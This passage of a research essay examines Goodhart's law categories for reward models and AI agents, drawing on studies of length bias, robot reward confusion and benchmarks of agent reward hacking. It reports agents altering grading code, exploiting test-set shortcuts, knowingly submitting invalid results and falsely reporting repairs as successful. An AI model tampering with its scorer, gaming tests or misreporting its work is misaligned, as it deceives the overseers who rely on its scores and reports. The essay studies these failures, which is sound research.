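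This doesn't quite refute the derivation, which divides a fixed distance among the rounds, because Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps in every round. If each round goes too far, then under the same formula, the losses add up. With the invented coefficients, a round covering a distance of 25 ends at about −0.55, so four of them would end at about −2.2. The derivation's optimistic result requires each round to stop in time, which takes some knowledge of where the peak is.

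Pooling the data doesn't isolate the extremal effect, because by the fourth round the reward model has four times as many comparisons, and more data helps anyway. Wolf and colleagues also trained reward models on only the latest round's preferences, which gives a more informative result. These models had no more data than the first-round model, but their data came from optimized outputs, and they did much better at high KL divergence. Beyond a divergence of about 200, first-round gold scores became negative, while those from later rounds stayed positive. Wolf and colleagues don't state that the original model scores zero, so a negative score here doesn't rule out independent noise. But regressional error doesn't obviously explain why the source of the data should matter so much when the amount stays the same.

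Wolf and colleagues also measured how much the distributions of proxy and gold scores differed during training. In every round, the difference grew again once the language model's outputs had moved well beyond those used to train the reward model, and it grew fastest in the first round. An extremal failure would produce this pattern, whereas a proxy that stayed equally accurate would have been evidence against the category. The evidence is indirect, because two reward models can produce the same distribution of scores while disagreeing about individual answers.

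## Can causal failures be told apart from the others by experiment?

Answer length shows why causal failures are hard to identify. The failure is causal if length merely accompanies quality, and extremal if length improves quality only up to a point. Gao, Schulman and Hilton give both examples in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. In other experiments, they had seen optimized models write very long answers when a short one would have been preferable, which fits either explanation. Their curves of proxy against goal may not separate causal effects from regressional ones either.

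A curve can't settle this, but an experiment that changes length and nothing else might.

### What each causal graph predicts

In a causal graph, arrows run from causes to effects. Suppose a reward model scores every long answer 1 and every short answer 0. Length might improve quality, perhaps by leaving more room to explain. Length and quality might instead share a cause, such as how much the writer knows. Or length might affect the score but have no connection with quality.

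Suppose half of all answers are long and half are good. Where length and quality are correlated, suppose 80% of long answers and 20% of short ones are good. The table shows the share of good answers after either keeping only the answers that were already long or lengthening every short one.

| Causal graph | Keep the long answers | Lengthen the short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Length → quality | 80% | 80% |
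| Length ← knowledge → quality | 80% | 50% |
| No path between length and quality | 50% | 50% |

The average score is 1 in all six cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them. Only the shared-cause row shows causal Goodhart, because selecting longer answers raises the share of good ones from 50% to 80%, while lengthening answers doesn't improve them. This example contradicts Gao and colleagues' statement that selecting on such a feature would not improve quality. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the causal category for interventions, so the length example belongs there only if optimization teaches a model to pad its answers.

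Lengthening alone can't distinguish the two lower rows, because it leaves quality unchanged in both. An experimenter also needs to know whether length and quality were correlated to begin with. If they weren't, length is noise in the score, and selecting on it is a regressional error.

Reinforcement learning could make the model give more of the long answers it already gives, 80% of which are good, or it could teach the model to pad. Comparing the quality of equally long answers from before and after training would help show which had happened.

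Testing the extremal account requires lengthening answers by different amounts. If length helps up to 300 words, lengthening an answer from 100 words to 200 improves it, but lengthening one from 300 to 600 does not. If length and quality only share a cause, neither change improves the answer.

### Rewarding length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied answer length in reinforcement learning from human feedback. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences: WebGPT (general questions, judged by people), Stack (technical questions, ranked by upvotes) and RLCD (conversations, with automatically generated preferences). Average answer length grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

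They then compared rewards before and after training among answers of similar length. Only 2% of the reward gain on WebGPT and 27% on RLCD remained, against 53% on Stack. The WebGPT and Stack figures are unreliable because the lengths hardly overlapped, but with a stronger KL penalty only 15% remained on WebGPT and 19% on RLCD. Training therefore raised the score largely by making answers longer. This comparison doesn't measure quality, so it can't show whether the extra length was worthless.

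A second experiment replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by how close they were to a target length. The table compares training on this formula with ordinary training and with picking the longest of eight answers from the original model. The percentages are win rates against the original model, as decided by a panel of simulated judges built from language models.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
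|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the reward model | 58% (230 tokens) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Trained on length alone | 56% (118 tokens) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Longest of eight answers | 48% (141 tokens) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

If length and quality only shared a cause, training for length should have done worse than selecting long answers. On WebGPT and RLCD, training did better, even though the trained answers were shorter. The judges may well favor long answers, as Singhal and colleagues warn, but that bias can't explain why the shorter ones won more often.

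The more likely explanation is that training on length also changed the content. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to become more descriptive to write more. When they removed the penalty, answers on WebGPT and RLCD grew to more than 160 tokens, but win rates dropped to 53% and 51%. Their experiment shows that some reward models add little beyond a preference for length, but it doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the content seems to have changed too.

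They came closer by altering the preference data. In the original data, the longer answer won 56% to 63% of the time. They discarded comparisons until longer answers had no advantage and trained new reward models on the rest. On Stack, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.55 to −0.09, and the resulting language model wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than before any training. It beat the ordinarily trained model 57% of the time, although the new reward model was less accurate on test comparisons (62% against 70%). This is fairly good evidence that the preference for length had been harmful on Stack. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, and the resulting model won only 44% of the time.

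Later work often reports a correlation without testing for causation. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained to satisfy checklists nearly tripled the length of its answers, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer answers satisfied more of the items that required something to be present. They also contained more claims that could be false, so length may have raised the score while lowering accuracy. The paper presents this only as a correlation.

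### Changing one feature at a time

Language models can rewrite an answer to be longer, but they tend to change other things as well. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by rewriting twice. To measure the effect of length, a model shortens a long answer and then lengthens the shortened version, and the two rewrites are compared instead of comparing one with the original. Any tidying-up that happens in every rewrite then cancels out.

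One of their tests shows why this matters. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked a model to rewrite the reviews so that they didn't, changing nothing else. One review scored −7.6 with typos and −5.6 after the rewrite, which suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. But the model had also fixed the typos, and when it rewrote the review to start with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6, so the vowel had no effect.

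With real reward models, the double rewrite gave much smaller effects of length than a plain comparison of long and short answers. Reber and colleagues conclude that "length bias" may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. They assume that the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and don't interact with the feature under study. Their method measures only the feature's effect on the score, so showing causal Goodhart also requires evidence that the same change doesn't improve the answer.

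In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used double rewrites to exaggerate one of five features (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness) and showed the resulting pairs to four reward models and to people. Three people judged each pair, with 100 pairs per feature.

The models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, and people mostly made the same choice, so adding a list seems to raise both the score and the human judgment. For jargon and vagueness, however, the models' choices differed from the human majority's more than half the time. The models chose the longer version in 60.1% of cases, and their choices on length also differed substantially from people's.

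Jargon comes closest to showing the difference between a feature that occurs naturally and one that is added deliberately. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. When Bharadwaj and colleagues added jargon and tried to keep everything else fixed, its correlation with human preference was lower. A shared cause would produce this difference, for instance if experts write better answers and also use more technical terms. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest another explanation, that judges notice a feature more when it is isolated. The two sets of comparisons also involved different questions and different people. The study didn't optimize a language model, so it shows that causal Goodhart could arise this way, but not that it does during training.

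The goal is easier to measure in mathematics, because a solution can be rewritten without changing its final answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) had solutions rewritten to at least two or three times their length and tested whether reward models still chose the correct solution over an incorrect one. Four of the five models did worse when the correct solution was verbose, and the accuracy of one, AllenAI-Llama-8B, fell from 81.2% to 56.2%. The exception, DeBERTa, rose from 49.5% to 83.7%. After a correction that the paper calls nulling, DeBERTa scored below 50% on both kinds of solution, so its higher score on verbose ones was probably due to their length. These reward models respond to length itself, but most of them penalized it here, so training a language model against those would favor shorter solutions.

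Whether length affects correctness is a separate question. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) studied the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Adding words without changing the plan had essentially no benefit for separately trained models, and meaningless filler of equal length did not reproduce the benefit of real reasoning. A gain of 1 to 4 percentage points remained when a capable model wrote the longer version. For reasoning, then, content seems to produce most of the correlation between length and success, and fuller prose contributes a little.

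Word limits are a less precise intervention. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) describes its experiments, in which seven models had to solve mathematics problems in under 50 words, as causal interventions on length. But such a limit can also force a model to drop steps of its reasoning, so a change in accuracy may not be due to length.

### Training on edited answers

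If reward models fail because they give high scores to the wrong features, training them on edited examples should help correct them. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the rejected answer had an exaggerated feature. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length, and it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists.

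People liked the lists, so training the reward model to penalize them removed something that belonged in the score. A developer who penalizes a feature without first testing its effect on the goal can make the proxy worse.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that trains reward models without naming the bad features. Crome uses a language model to identify attributes that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy, and to create versions of the answer in which one attribute is better or worse. It also places pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labels them as tied, so that the reward model learns to ignore differences that have nothing to do with the question. With one base model, accuracy on a standard test of reward models rose from 81.2% to 87.8%. Crome also did better than an earlier method on 21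 of 23 kinds of superficial change, such as paraphrasing or added irrelevant text.

When the reward models chose among 4 answers, a language-model judge preferred Crome's choice 28% of the time and an ordinary reward model's choice 14% of the time, with ties in the rest. With 32 answers, it preferred Crome's choice 45% of the time and the ordinary model's 22%, so Crome's advantage persisted under stronger selection. But Crome's causal graph assumes that length and formatting don't affect true quality, and the experiments don't test this. Better training data would also reduce regressional and extremal errors, so the improvement doesn't show that the errors it removed were causal.

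The word "causal" in a paper's title is a poor guide to its evidence. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) trains a reward model to separate causal features from others, but it checks for length bias by plotting the average reward of existing answers against their length. Reber and colleagues found this simple comparison misleading.

### Causal confusion in robots

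Simulations make the goal easier to measure because the programmer writes the true reward. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons of simulated robot behavior, then trained robots to maximize the learned reward.

| Task | Accuracy of learned reward on test pairs | Success when trained on learned reward | Success when trained on true reward |
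|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the failing robot scored higher on the learned reward than the robot trained on the true reward, so the fault lay in the learned reward and not in the robot's training.

The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. Speed was slightly correlated with success in the training data but played no part in the true reward. When Tien and colleagues removed such irrelevant inputs from the reward model, performance improved dramatically, and each one left in reduced it. They intervened on the reward model instead of the robot, but the result shows that the irrelevant inputs caused the failure.

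The failure was also extremal. Wrongly rewarding speed by a small amount does little harm at ordinary speeds, and the robot collected a large reward only by spinning far faster than anything in the training data. A cleaner test of the causal part would have been to increase the speed slightly, within the range of the training data, and check whether the learned reward rose while the true reward did not.

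The feeding robot failed for a different reason. Its reward model had learned to favor a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, instead of a smaller distance. In nearly all the training examples the spoon approached from the front, so the two agreed. The robot then moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. The spoon's position matters to the goal, and removing irrelevant inputs didn't help, so this looks like Manheim and Garrabrant's model insufficiency, a form of extremal Goodhart, although Tien and colleagues also discuss it under causal confusion.

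In a variant of the feeding task, the reward model couldn't observe the food. The robot brought the spoon close to the patient's mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the reward model could observe everything relevant. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the missing information was needed to learn what to reward but not to do the task. This is a fairly clean causal failure, since the robot raised the proxy without feeding the patient.

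"Causal confusion" is thus a broader term than causal Goodhart, since it covers any reliance on a misleading correlation, whether or not anyone acts on it. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of the video game CoinRun, in which agents that always find the coin on the right can learn to run right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin separates the two goals, but few features of written answers are as easy to change.

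### Incentives for people who adapt

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, gave the distinction between found and forced a formal treatment without using the Goodhart categories. They consider people who change their behavior in response to a scoring rule f. Each person chooses the change that gives the largest score after subtracting its cost. If Y is the quality the scorer cares about, the improvement that the rule produces is

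I(f) = E[Y after people adapt] − E[Y before].

They call the response improvement if I(f) is positive and gaming otherwise. For example, an employer who counts open-source contributions may get better programmers if contributing builds skill. But if skill merely leads people to contribute, rewarding contributions may not make anyone more skilled.

But the graph alone doesn't determine the outcome. In an example adapted from theirs, practice raises skill, skill raises contributions, and the employer scores only contributions. Let p and c be a person's changes in practice and contributions, with a cost of

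½(1.25p² + 2kpc + 1.25c²).

The person maximizes c minus this cost. If k = −0.75, practicing makes contributing easier, so the person raises contributions by 1.25 and practice by 0.75. Skill then rises by 0.75, even though contributions don't cause skill. If k = +0.75, each activity leaves less time for the other. Contributions still rise by 1.25, but practice and skill fall by 0.75.

The same scoring rule can therefore produce improvement or gaming, depending on which changes are easy to make. This may have happened in Singhal and colleagues' length experiment, where the KL penalty was larger for repetitive padding than for informative detail.

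Their main theorem concerns finding rules that produce improvement. Suppose we know which variables are directly connected but not which causes which, and we have a procedure that always finds an improving rule or reports that none exists. For each connection between two variables A and B, we use the procedure to look for a rule that improves B when people can change only A. It finds one if A causes B, and reports that none exists if B causes A, because changing A then has no effect on B. Running the procedure once per connection therefore reveals the direction of causation in all of them.

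Observational data can't in general reveal which way the causal arrows point, so no procedure that relies on such data alone can reliably design good incentives. The proof assumes that wherever there is an arrow, some available change to the cause would raise the effect on average. Miller and colleagues stress that these "are not hardness results per se", since experiments and ordinary causal inference remain available. Much of the earlier work had avoided the issue by assuming an answer. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) notes that the standard setting assumes people's true outcomes never change when they change their features, and drops that assumption.

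### Tampering with the score

In reward tampering, a system changes the process that produces its score. For example, a coding agent might edit the test file so that every test passes. This is the clearest case of what Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, because the edit changes the score but not the quality of the code.

Tampering with the scoring process is easy to test for if someone keeps a copy of that process out of the agent's reach. Suppose an agent's program passes 40 of 100 tests, and the agent rewrites the scoring file to report 100. The protected copy still reports 40. If the agent had instead written code that recognizes the tests and returns the expected answers, the copy would report 100 too. A protected copy would also fail to reveal padded answers or a reward model's errors on unfamiliar text, because in these cases the scorer is intact but gives the wrong scores.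 Detecting them requires a separate measure of the goal.

This case is clear because people built the scoring process and know what should influence it. With answer length, researchers have to discover the causal graph, which seems to vary with the task and the reward model. The causal category is therefore easiest to apply where the mechanism is already known. The category also doesn't predict whether an agent will tamper with the scoring process. That depends on what the agent can access and what its training has rewarded.

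Tampering is the kind of AI example that Garrabrant could not think of in 2017, and the safety researchers Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar also class it as causal. But in their own example of a teacher who changes grades, Manheim and Garrabrant count the change as metric manipulation only if the teacher is the one using the grades to pursue a goal. If the teacher is an agent working under someone else's measure, they class the case as adversarial. An AI system that alters its own score seems closer to the second teacher.

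## What happens when the system being measured works against the measure?

An AI system that alters its own score is a case of adversarial Goodhart only if it has a goal of its own. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton considered their language models too weak for adversarial strategies. But they thought it "entirely plausible" that later systems would be strong enough, and warned that the curves they had fitted might then no longer hold. They also suggested that adversarial Goodhart might bring abrupt changes that could not be predicted from earlier trends.

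The forecast covers both what models will be able to do and what will happen to the curves, but there is much more evidence on what models will be able to do.

### Agents that target the score

Models can now interfere with the systems that grade them. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) cites a June 2025 report from the evaluation group METR in which frontier models altered the code that scored them. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) describes a more serious case from the benchmark's development, in which Claude Opus 5 ran its own code on the part of the system that did the grading instead of completing the task. The researchers blame the poorly built environment, where they had accidentally left out the requirements for submitting an answer.

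It is harder to say how often agents cheat. In BaitBench, which Prasad and colleagues released in August 2026, an agent receives training data, a public test set and a program that scores its predictions on that set. The agent repeatedly revises its solution and checks the score until time runs out. The public data contain a shortcut that raises the score but is useless on a second, hidden test set.

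In one task, each row of data belongs to an "entity", such as a user or a device, and the value to predict is

y = βᵀx + b + noise,

where x stands for the row's 50 features, β for a fixed set of weights, and b for an offset specific to the entity. The features reveal nothing about b. But the same entities appear in the training and public test data, so an agent can recover the offset by averaging an entity's known values. The hidden set contains only new entities, so those averages are no help there. In another task, the public test rows have near-copies in the training data. The remaining task has labels that are coin flips, so no honest method can reliably beat 50%.

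Prasad and colleagues ran seven agents about 180 times each. Two language-model judges, given each agent's code and both of its scores, classified an average of 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% on the entity task, 72.5% on the near-copies and 16.3% on the coin flips. The instructions for half of the runs prohibited such shortcuts.

| Agent | Reward hacking without the rule | Reward hacking with the rule |
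|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |

The rule lowered the average rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and GPT-5.4 accounted for most of that drop. Kimi K2.5's rate was 46.8% in the runs where it recorded experiments. It looks much more honest than the other models overall because it recorded none in more than half of its runs.

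Incident-Arena, from October 2026, gives an agent a broken copy of a realistic application, such as a workplace messaging service, and an hour to repair it. Hidden checks test whether the service can handle continued traffic and whether the repair survives a restart. Fu and colleagues ran 3,000 trials on 20 tasks, and the best configuration passed 64.3% of the time.

Four language models also rated each trial for reward hacking on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of 0.3 or more meant suspicious behavior, such as looking for solution files, and a score of 0.85 or more meant a strategy for passing the checks without making the intended repair. Among the 2,272 trials that all four judges scored, the share scoring at least 0.3 ranged from 15.0% with Claude Opus 5 as judge to 68.3% with GPT-6 Astra. The share scoring at least 0.85 ranged from 0% to 3.2%.

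Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra ranked the trials in a similar order (rank correlation 0.85) but put only 51% of them in the same category. They seem to disagree about where cheating begins, so a cheating rate means little without the threshold used to calculate it. The judges also refused to score some trials, and if those were the most suspicious ones, all of these figures are too low.

BaitBench gives no clear sign that cheating rises with capability. Across all runs, Claude Opus 4.6 cheated somewhat more than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 (76.1% against 69.4%), but Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated slightly less than the smaller Gemini 3 Flash (62.2% against 65.3%).

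This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' forecast, which was about what models would be able to do. How often a model cheats also depends on how its developers trained it and what the task allows.

### Has anyone tested the forecast?

Researchers could test the warning about the curves by repeating the gold-model experiment with increasingly capable language models. They would fit each curve at small KL divergences, extrapolate it to larger ones, and check whether the stronger models depart from it. They would also need evidence that those models were manipulating the reward model, because the extrapolation can fail for other reasons.

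BaitBench and Incident-Arena measure how often agents cheat, but not how performance on the true goal changes as optimization against a reward model increases. They therefore can't test Gao and colleagues' warning that the curves describing this relationship "may" break down. The warning is also hard to refute because it is only about what may happen.

The closest early evidence, which Gao and colleagues cite, predates the forecast. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents on nine faulty rewards in four simulated settings: road traffic, epidemic response, insulin dosing and a video game. They mainly varied the size of the agents' neural networks, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell abruptly once the networks passed a certain size.

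One of the abrupt cases involved cars joining a highway. The designers wanted short journeys, but they rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks merged the car they controlled, which slowed the traffic a little. Larger networks stopped the car before it could merge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges at 24 meters per second and the others slow from 30 to 27, the average speed is about 26.9. If it never moves, the others stay at 30 and the average is about 28.6, even though its passengers never arrive.

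In another case, the agent set restrictions during a simulated epidemic, and its reward left out political consequences. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before the public could see much sign of infection. This kept both hospital use and average restrictions low, but Pan and colleagues count it as a worse result because it could cause unrest. Larger networks did not always do harm. In the video game, where the true goal was to score points, one faulty reward favored surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks generally survived longer, which also earned them more points.

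These results support the worry that a smooth trend can end without warning, but they aren't evidence of adversarial Goodhart. The traffic controller had no goal apart from the reward its designers gave it, and nothing suggests that it modeled its designers. Blocking the ramp scored better than merging, and only the larger networks learned to block it. A small increase in ability can therefore cause a large change in behavior without any hostile agent.

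A sudden break in Gao and colleagues' curves would be ambiguous for the same reason. They associate such breaks with adversarial Goodhart, but *Embedded Agency* describes sharp changes with little or no warning as typical of extremal Goodhart.

### What makes a failure adversarial?

Manheim and Garrabrant's 2018 definition of an adversarial failure requires an agent that knows what measure someone else is optimizing and has a different goal from theirs. Later descriptions are often looser. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes the category as adversaries trying to game the chosen proxy. Gao and colleagues say it occurs when the model being trained "actively manipulates the proxy". Neither mentions a different goal.

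BaitBench does not use the term "adversarial", and its definition of reward hacking covers more than adversarial behavior. The judges' instructions also count as reward hacking cases where "ordinary optimization" produced a solution that did well on the public test but not on the hidden one. The 57.1% rate is therefore weak evidence of how many agents worked against the researchers.

In the entity task, the instructions told agents to get the lowest possible error on the public test. Without the extra rule, they did not forbid averaging an entity's training values, and their sample log lists "try target mean by group" as an ordinary experiment. This method would be sensible for a company that wants predictions about its existing customers. It fails here because the researchers wanted predictions about new entities but had not told the agents so.

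Runs with the extra rule are better evidence because the agents had been told clearly what the researchers did not want. The average cheating rate in those runs was still 54.0%. But some of the cheating without the rule may have come from misunderstanding, especially for GPT-5.4, whose rate fell by 24 points once it had the rule.

Prasad and colleagues also used a language-model judge to check whether agents showed awareness of what they were doing. Six of the seven agents showed some awareness in at least 88% of the runs that both original judges had classified as hacking. However, agents also counted as aware if they thought the shortcut was a good idea. DeepSeek V4 Pro presented the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9% of these runs and questioned its validity in only 1.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the shortcut's validity in 34.7% and submitted the result anyway. Knowingly submitting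 an invalid result is closer to adversarial behavior than treating the shortcut as a good strategy.

It is also hard to decide what goal a trained model has. If its goal is just the reward, every reinforcement learning run is a case of the cobra effect, because the developer rewards an agent for raising the proxy. The adversarial category would then cover every proxy failure in reinforcement learning, including the traffic controller and every padded answer. The category is useful only if it requires a goal that the agent would have even without the measure.

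*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* sorts exploits by their target instead. A model might exploit surface features of an answer, shortcuts in reasoning, the evaluator's weaknesses, or the tools and tests around it. The target is easier to observe than the model's goal, but identifying the target doesn't establish the goal. A coding agent might change a test to raise its score or to fix what it takes to be a mistake in the test.

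Fu and colleagues show how an error can look like deceit. They modified one repair task so that a hidden process brought the fault back about once a second and no repair could last. Agents had to report whether they had fixed the fault, and in 11 of 17 runs they reported success. A grader that relied on these false reports would have passed them. But in every case, the agent had just run a test that succeeded before the fault returned. The agents were overconfident, and the records give no reason to think they were lying.

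Researchers could get better evidence by comparing how an agent behaves when it knows how it will be scored and when it doesn't. If the failure appears only when they disclose the measure, the agent is responding to the measure. Knowledge of the measure isn't the cause if the agent fails in the same way in both cases. This test works only if the agent hasn't already learned the measure in training.

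Changing its behavior after learning the measure doesn't show that an agent has a different goal, because a cooperative agent may take the measure as a description of what people want. For example, students who learn that an exam covers three chapters may study only those chapters because they think the teacher wants them to. The experimenter should also state the real goal plainly and vary whether the agent gains from a high score. An agent would fit the 2018 definition well if it understood the goal but exploited the measure only when it knew the measure and stood to gain.

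Neither BaitBench nor Incident-Arena makes this comparison. BaitBench always lets agents see their public score, and Incident-Arena always hides its checks. The difference between their cheating rates can't replace the comparison, because the two benchmarks also differ in their tasks, models and definitions of cheating.

### Scoring people who know the formula

Economists have made the comparison with people. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. The researchers built an app that recorded how participants used their phones and paid them based on that use. The experiment imitated lending systems that use phone records to decide how much someone can borrow. Borrowers have learned to manipulate these systems.

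In some weeks, participants had no reason to change their behavior. In others, the app paid them for a single behavior at a randomly chosen rate, such as 3 shillings for each text message they sent in the evening. This let the researchers estimate how costly each behavior was to manipulate.

Later, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as, for example, high earners. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) randomly varied what participants knew and how they were scored. Some participants saw the scoring formula, along with sliders showing how much different behavior would earn, while others knew only what the app was meant to predict. The formula was either a standard one, fitted to people's ordinary phone use, or a "robust" one that allowed for manipulation.

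The robust formula relies on a simple model of how people respond. Suppose someone earns β for each extra unit of a behavior, and a extra units cost them ½ca² in effort and money. They gain most by choosing

a = β/c.

The researchers estimated c, in cents, at about 0.035 for sending texts and 0.48 for making calls. A reward of one cent per action would therefore lead people to send about 29 extra texts a week but make only about 2 extra calls.

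In this model, manipulation does harm mainly because some people find it easier than others. If everyone found it equally easy, everyone's total would rise by the same amount, and the formula could subtract it. But a rich person might normally send 50 texts a week and a poor person 30. If the reward leads the rich person to send 10 more and the poor person 40 more, the poor person looks richer, at 70 texts to 60. In the experiment, people who described themselves as good with technology found it easier to manipulate their behavior.

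To fit a standard formula with one behavior, researchers choose a constant α and a weight β that minimize the sum over people of (yᵢ − α − βxᵢ)², where yᵢ is what they want to predict and xᵢ is the person's normal behavior. To fit the robust formula, they replace xᵢ with xᵢ + β/cᵢ, the behavior they expect once people respond to the reward. The robust formula fits the original data slightly worse, but it should predict better once people know the formula.

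In the 2023 version of *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight), disclosure reduced the predictive performance of standard formulas by 17% on average and that of robust formulas by 6%. The 2020 version gave the losses as 23% and about 8%, so the exact sizes depend on the analysis, but robust formulas lost less in both versions.

This is a much clearer case of adversarial Goodhart than any of the AI examples, because the participants wanted money while the researchers wanted accurate guesses. Participants who knew the formula and those who didn't both stood to gain from a high score, so the additional loss came from knowing the formula. It is also a case of causal Goodhart, because sending more texts doesn't make anyone richer.

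The adversarial category implies that disclosure will weaken the measure, but not by how much. The researchers' model used the estimated costs to predict the size of the effect. For income, it predicted that disclosure would raise the standard formula's typical error from $3.57 to $3.88, and the robust formula's only from $3.58 to $3.59. For intelligence, it predicted that disclosing the standard formula would raise the error only from $4.97 to $4.99. These are forecasts from a fitted model rather than observed errors, but the 2023 paper reports that the robust approach also predicted real performance under disclosure more accurately than the standard one.

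In some of the 2020 simulations, manipulation improved the scorer's predictions because the ability to manipulate a behavior was itself a sign of the quality being predicted. An agent that pursues its own goal therefore doesn't always weaken the link between the measure and the scorer's goal.

The experiment also indicates how much Garrabrant's remedy of keeping the measure secret would help. Björkegren and colleagues estimate that disclosing the formulas would reduce performance by less than 8%, provided that the disclosed formula accounts for manipulation. Manheim also recommends secrecy in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, along with choosing measures at random or after the fact, but warns that secrecy can make a measure seem unfair. In this setting, the benefit of secrecy seems small enough that fairness could outweigh it.

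It is unclear how far these numbers apply to AI agents. If more capable agents find manipulation easier, c falls and the response β/c grows, so a formula that resists manipulation by today's agents might fail against later ones. In this model the decline would be gradual, unlike the abrupt changes that Gao and colleagues had in mind.

### Is it a separate mechanism?

In *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Manheim (2018) explains multi-agent failures in terms of those that can affect a single agent: regressional error, two kinds of extremal error and causal error. When there are several agents, one agent's actions can cause any of these failures for another.

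Manheim argues that the common factor in multi-agent failures is models that don't fully account for what other agents will do, rather than conflicting goals. The definition covers cases with and without malice. Two automated sellers on Amazon each set their price for a biology book based on the other's and drove it up to tens of millions of dollars, though neither was trying to exploit the other. The energy company Enron, by contrast, exploited an electricity market by using its knowledge of the pricing rules to plan maintenance that would move prices in its favor.

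In one of Manheim's models, a victim selects on a noisy score, and an opponent can exploit the ordinary regressional error by choosing cases where the noise is large. If the goal and the noise both start with variance 1, the best of 1,000 candidates scores about 4.6 on average and has an expected goal value of about 2.3. If the opponent then fills the pool with candidates whose noise has variance 9, the best score rises to about 10.2, but the expected goal value falls to about 1.0. A victim who still relied on the old variance would expect a goal value of 5.1.

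The regressional formula still gives the right answer here if the victim knows the new variance. The opponent has not created a new way for the proxy and the goal to diverge. But the old data no longer describe the pool, and the opponent can change the pool again in response to any correction. An estimate from past data, which worked fairly well for Hu and Tang's first-generation rewrites, would therefore be much less reliable against an opponent.

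Manheim's account is a reason not to treat the adversarial category as a fourth mechanism, but the category still distinguishes failures that need different remedies. Manheim writes that limiting optimization, for instance by quantilization, can prevent accidental failures but does not protect against agents who set out to exploit the system. For example, a coach who picks at random from the tallest 1% of players avoids relying on the single most extreme case, but this doesn't help if a players' representative has already filled that group with clients who can't play.

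## Do people sort the same failures into the same categories?

Failures in different categories need different remedies, so the four categories are useful only if two people usually put the same failure in the same one. If they disagree, any prediction based on the category depends on who chose it. Agreement wouldn't prove that the categories predict anything, since people can choose the same category for superficial reasons.

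*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* proposed testing the taxonomy by sorting known examples of Goodhart's law into its categories. The examples could come from a public list of AI systems that met their stated objectives in unintended ways, Wikipedia's article on perverse incentives, and a paper on mesa-optimization, in which training produces a system that is itself an optimizer with its own objective. The post also warned that it is hard to show that the categories don't overlap, because the taxonomy defines the adversarial category in different terms from the others.

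Nobody seems to have carried out the whole project, but several people have done parts of it.

### Krakovna and Kumar's mapping

In 2019 Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar sorted kinds of AI safety problem, though not individual incidents, in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*. They started from a scheme with three descriptions of an agent's objective: the ideal (what the designer wants), the design (what the designer states) and the revealed (what the agent's behavior implies). They added the "model" specification, which is the best proxy that the designer's chosen formalism can express, and the "implementation", which is the code that runs. They then assigned each kind of problem to a gap between two neighboring descriptions.

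| Gap | Problem | Category |
|---|---|---|
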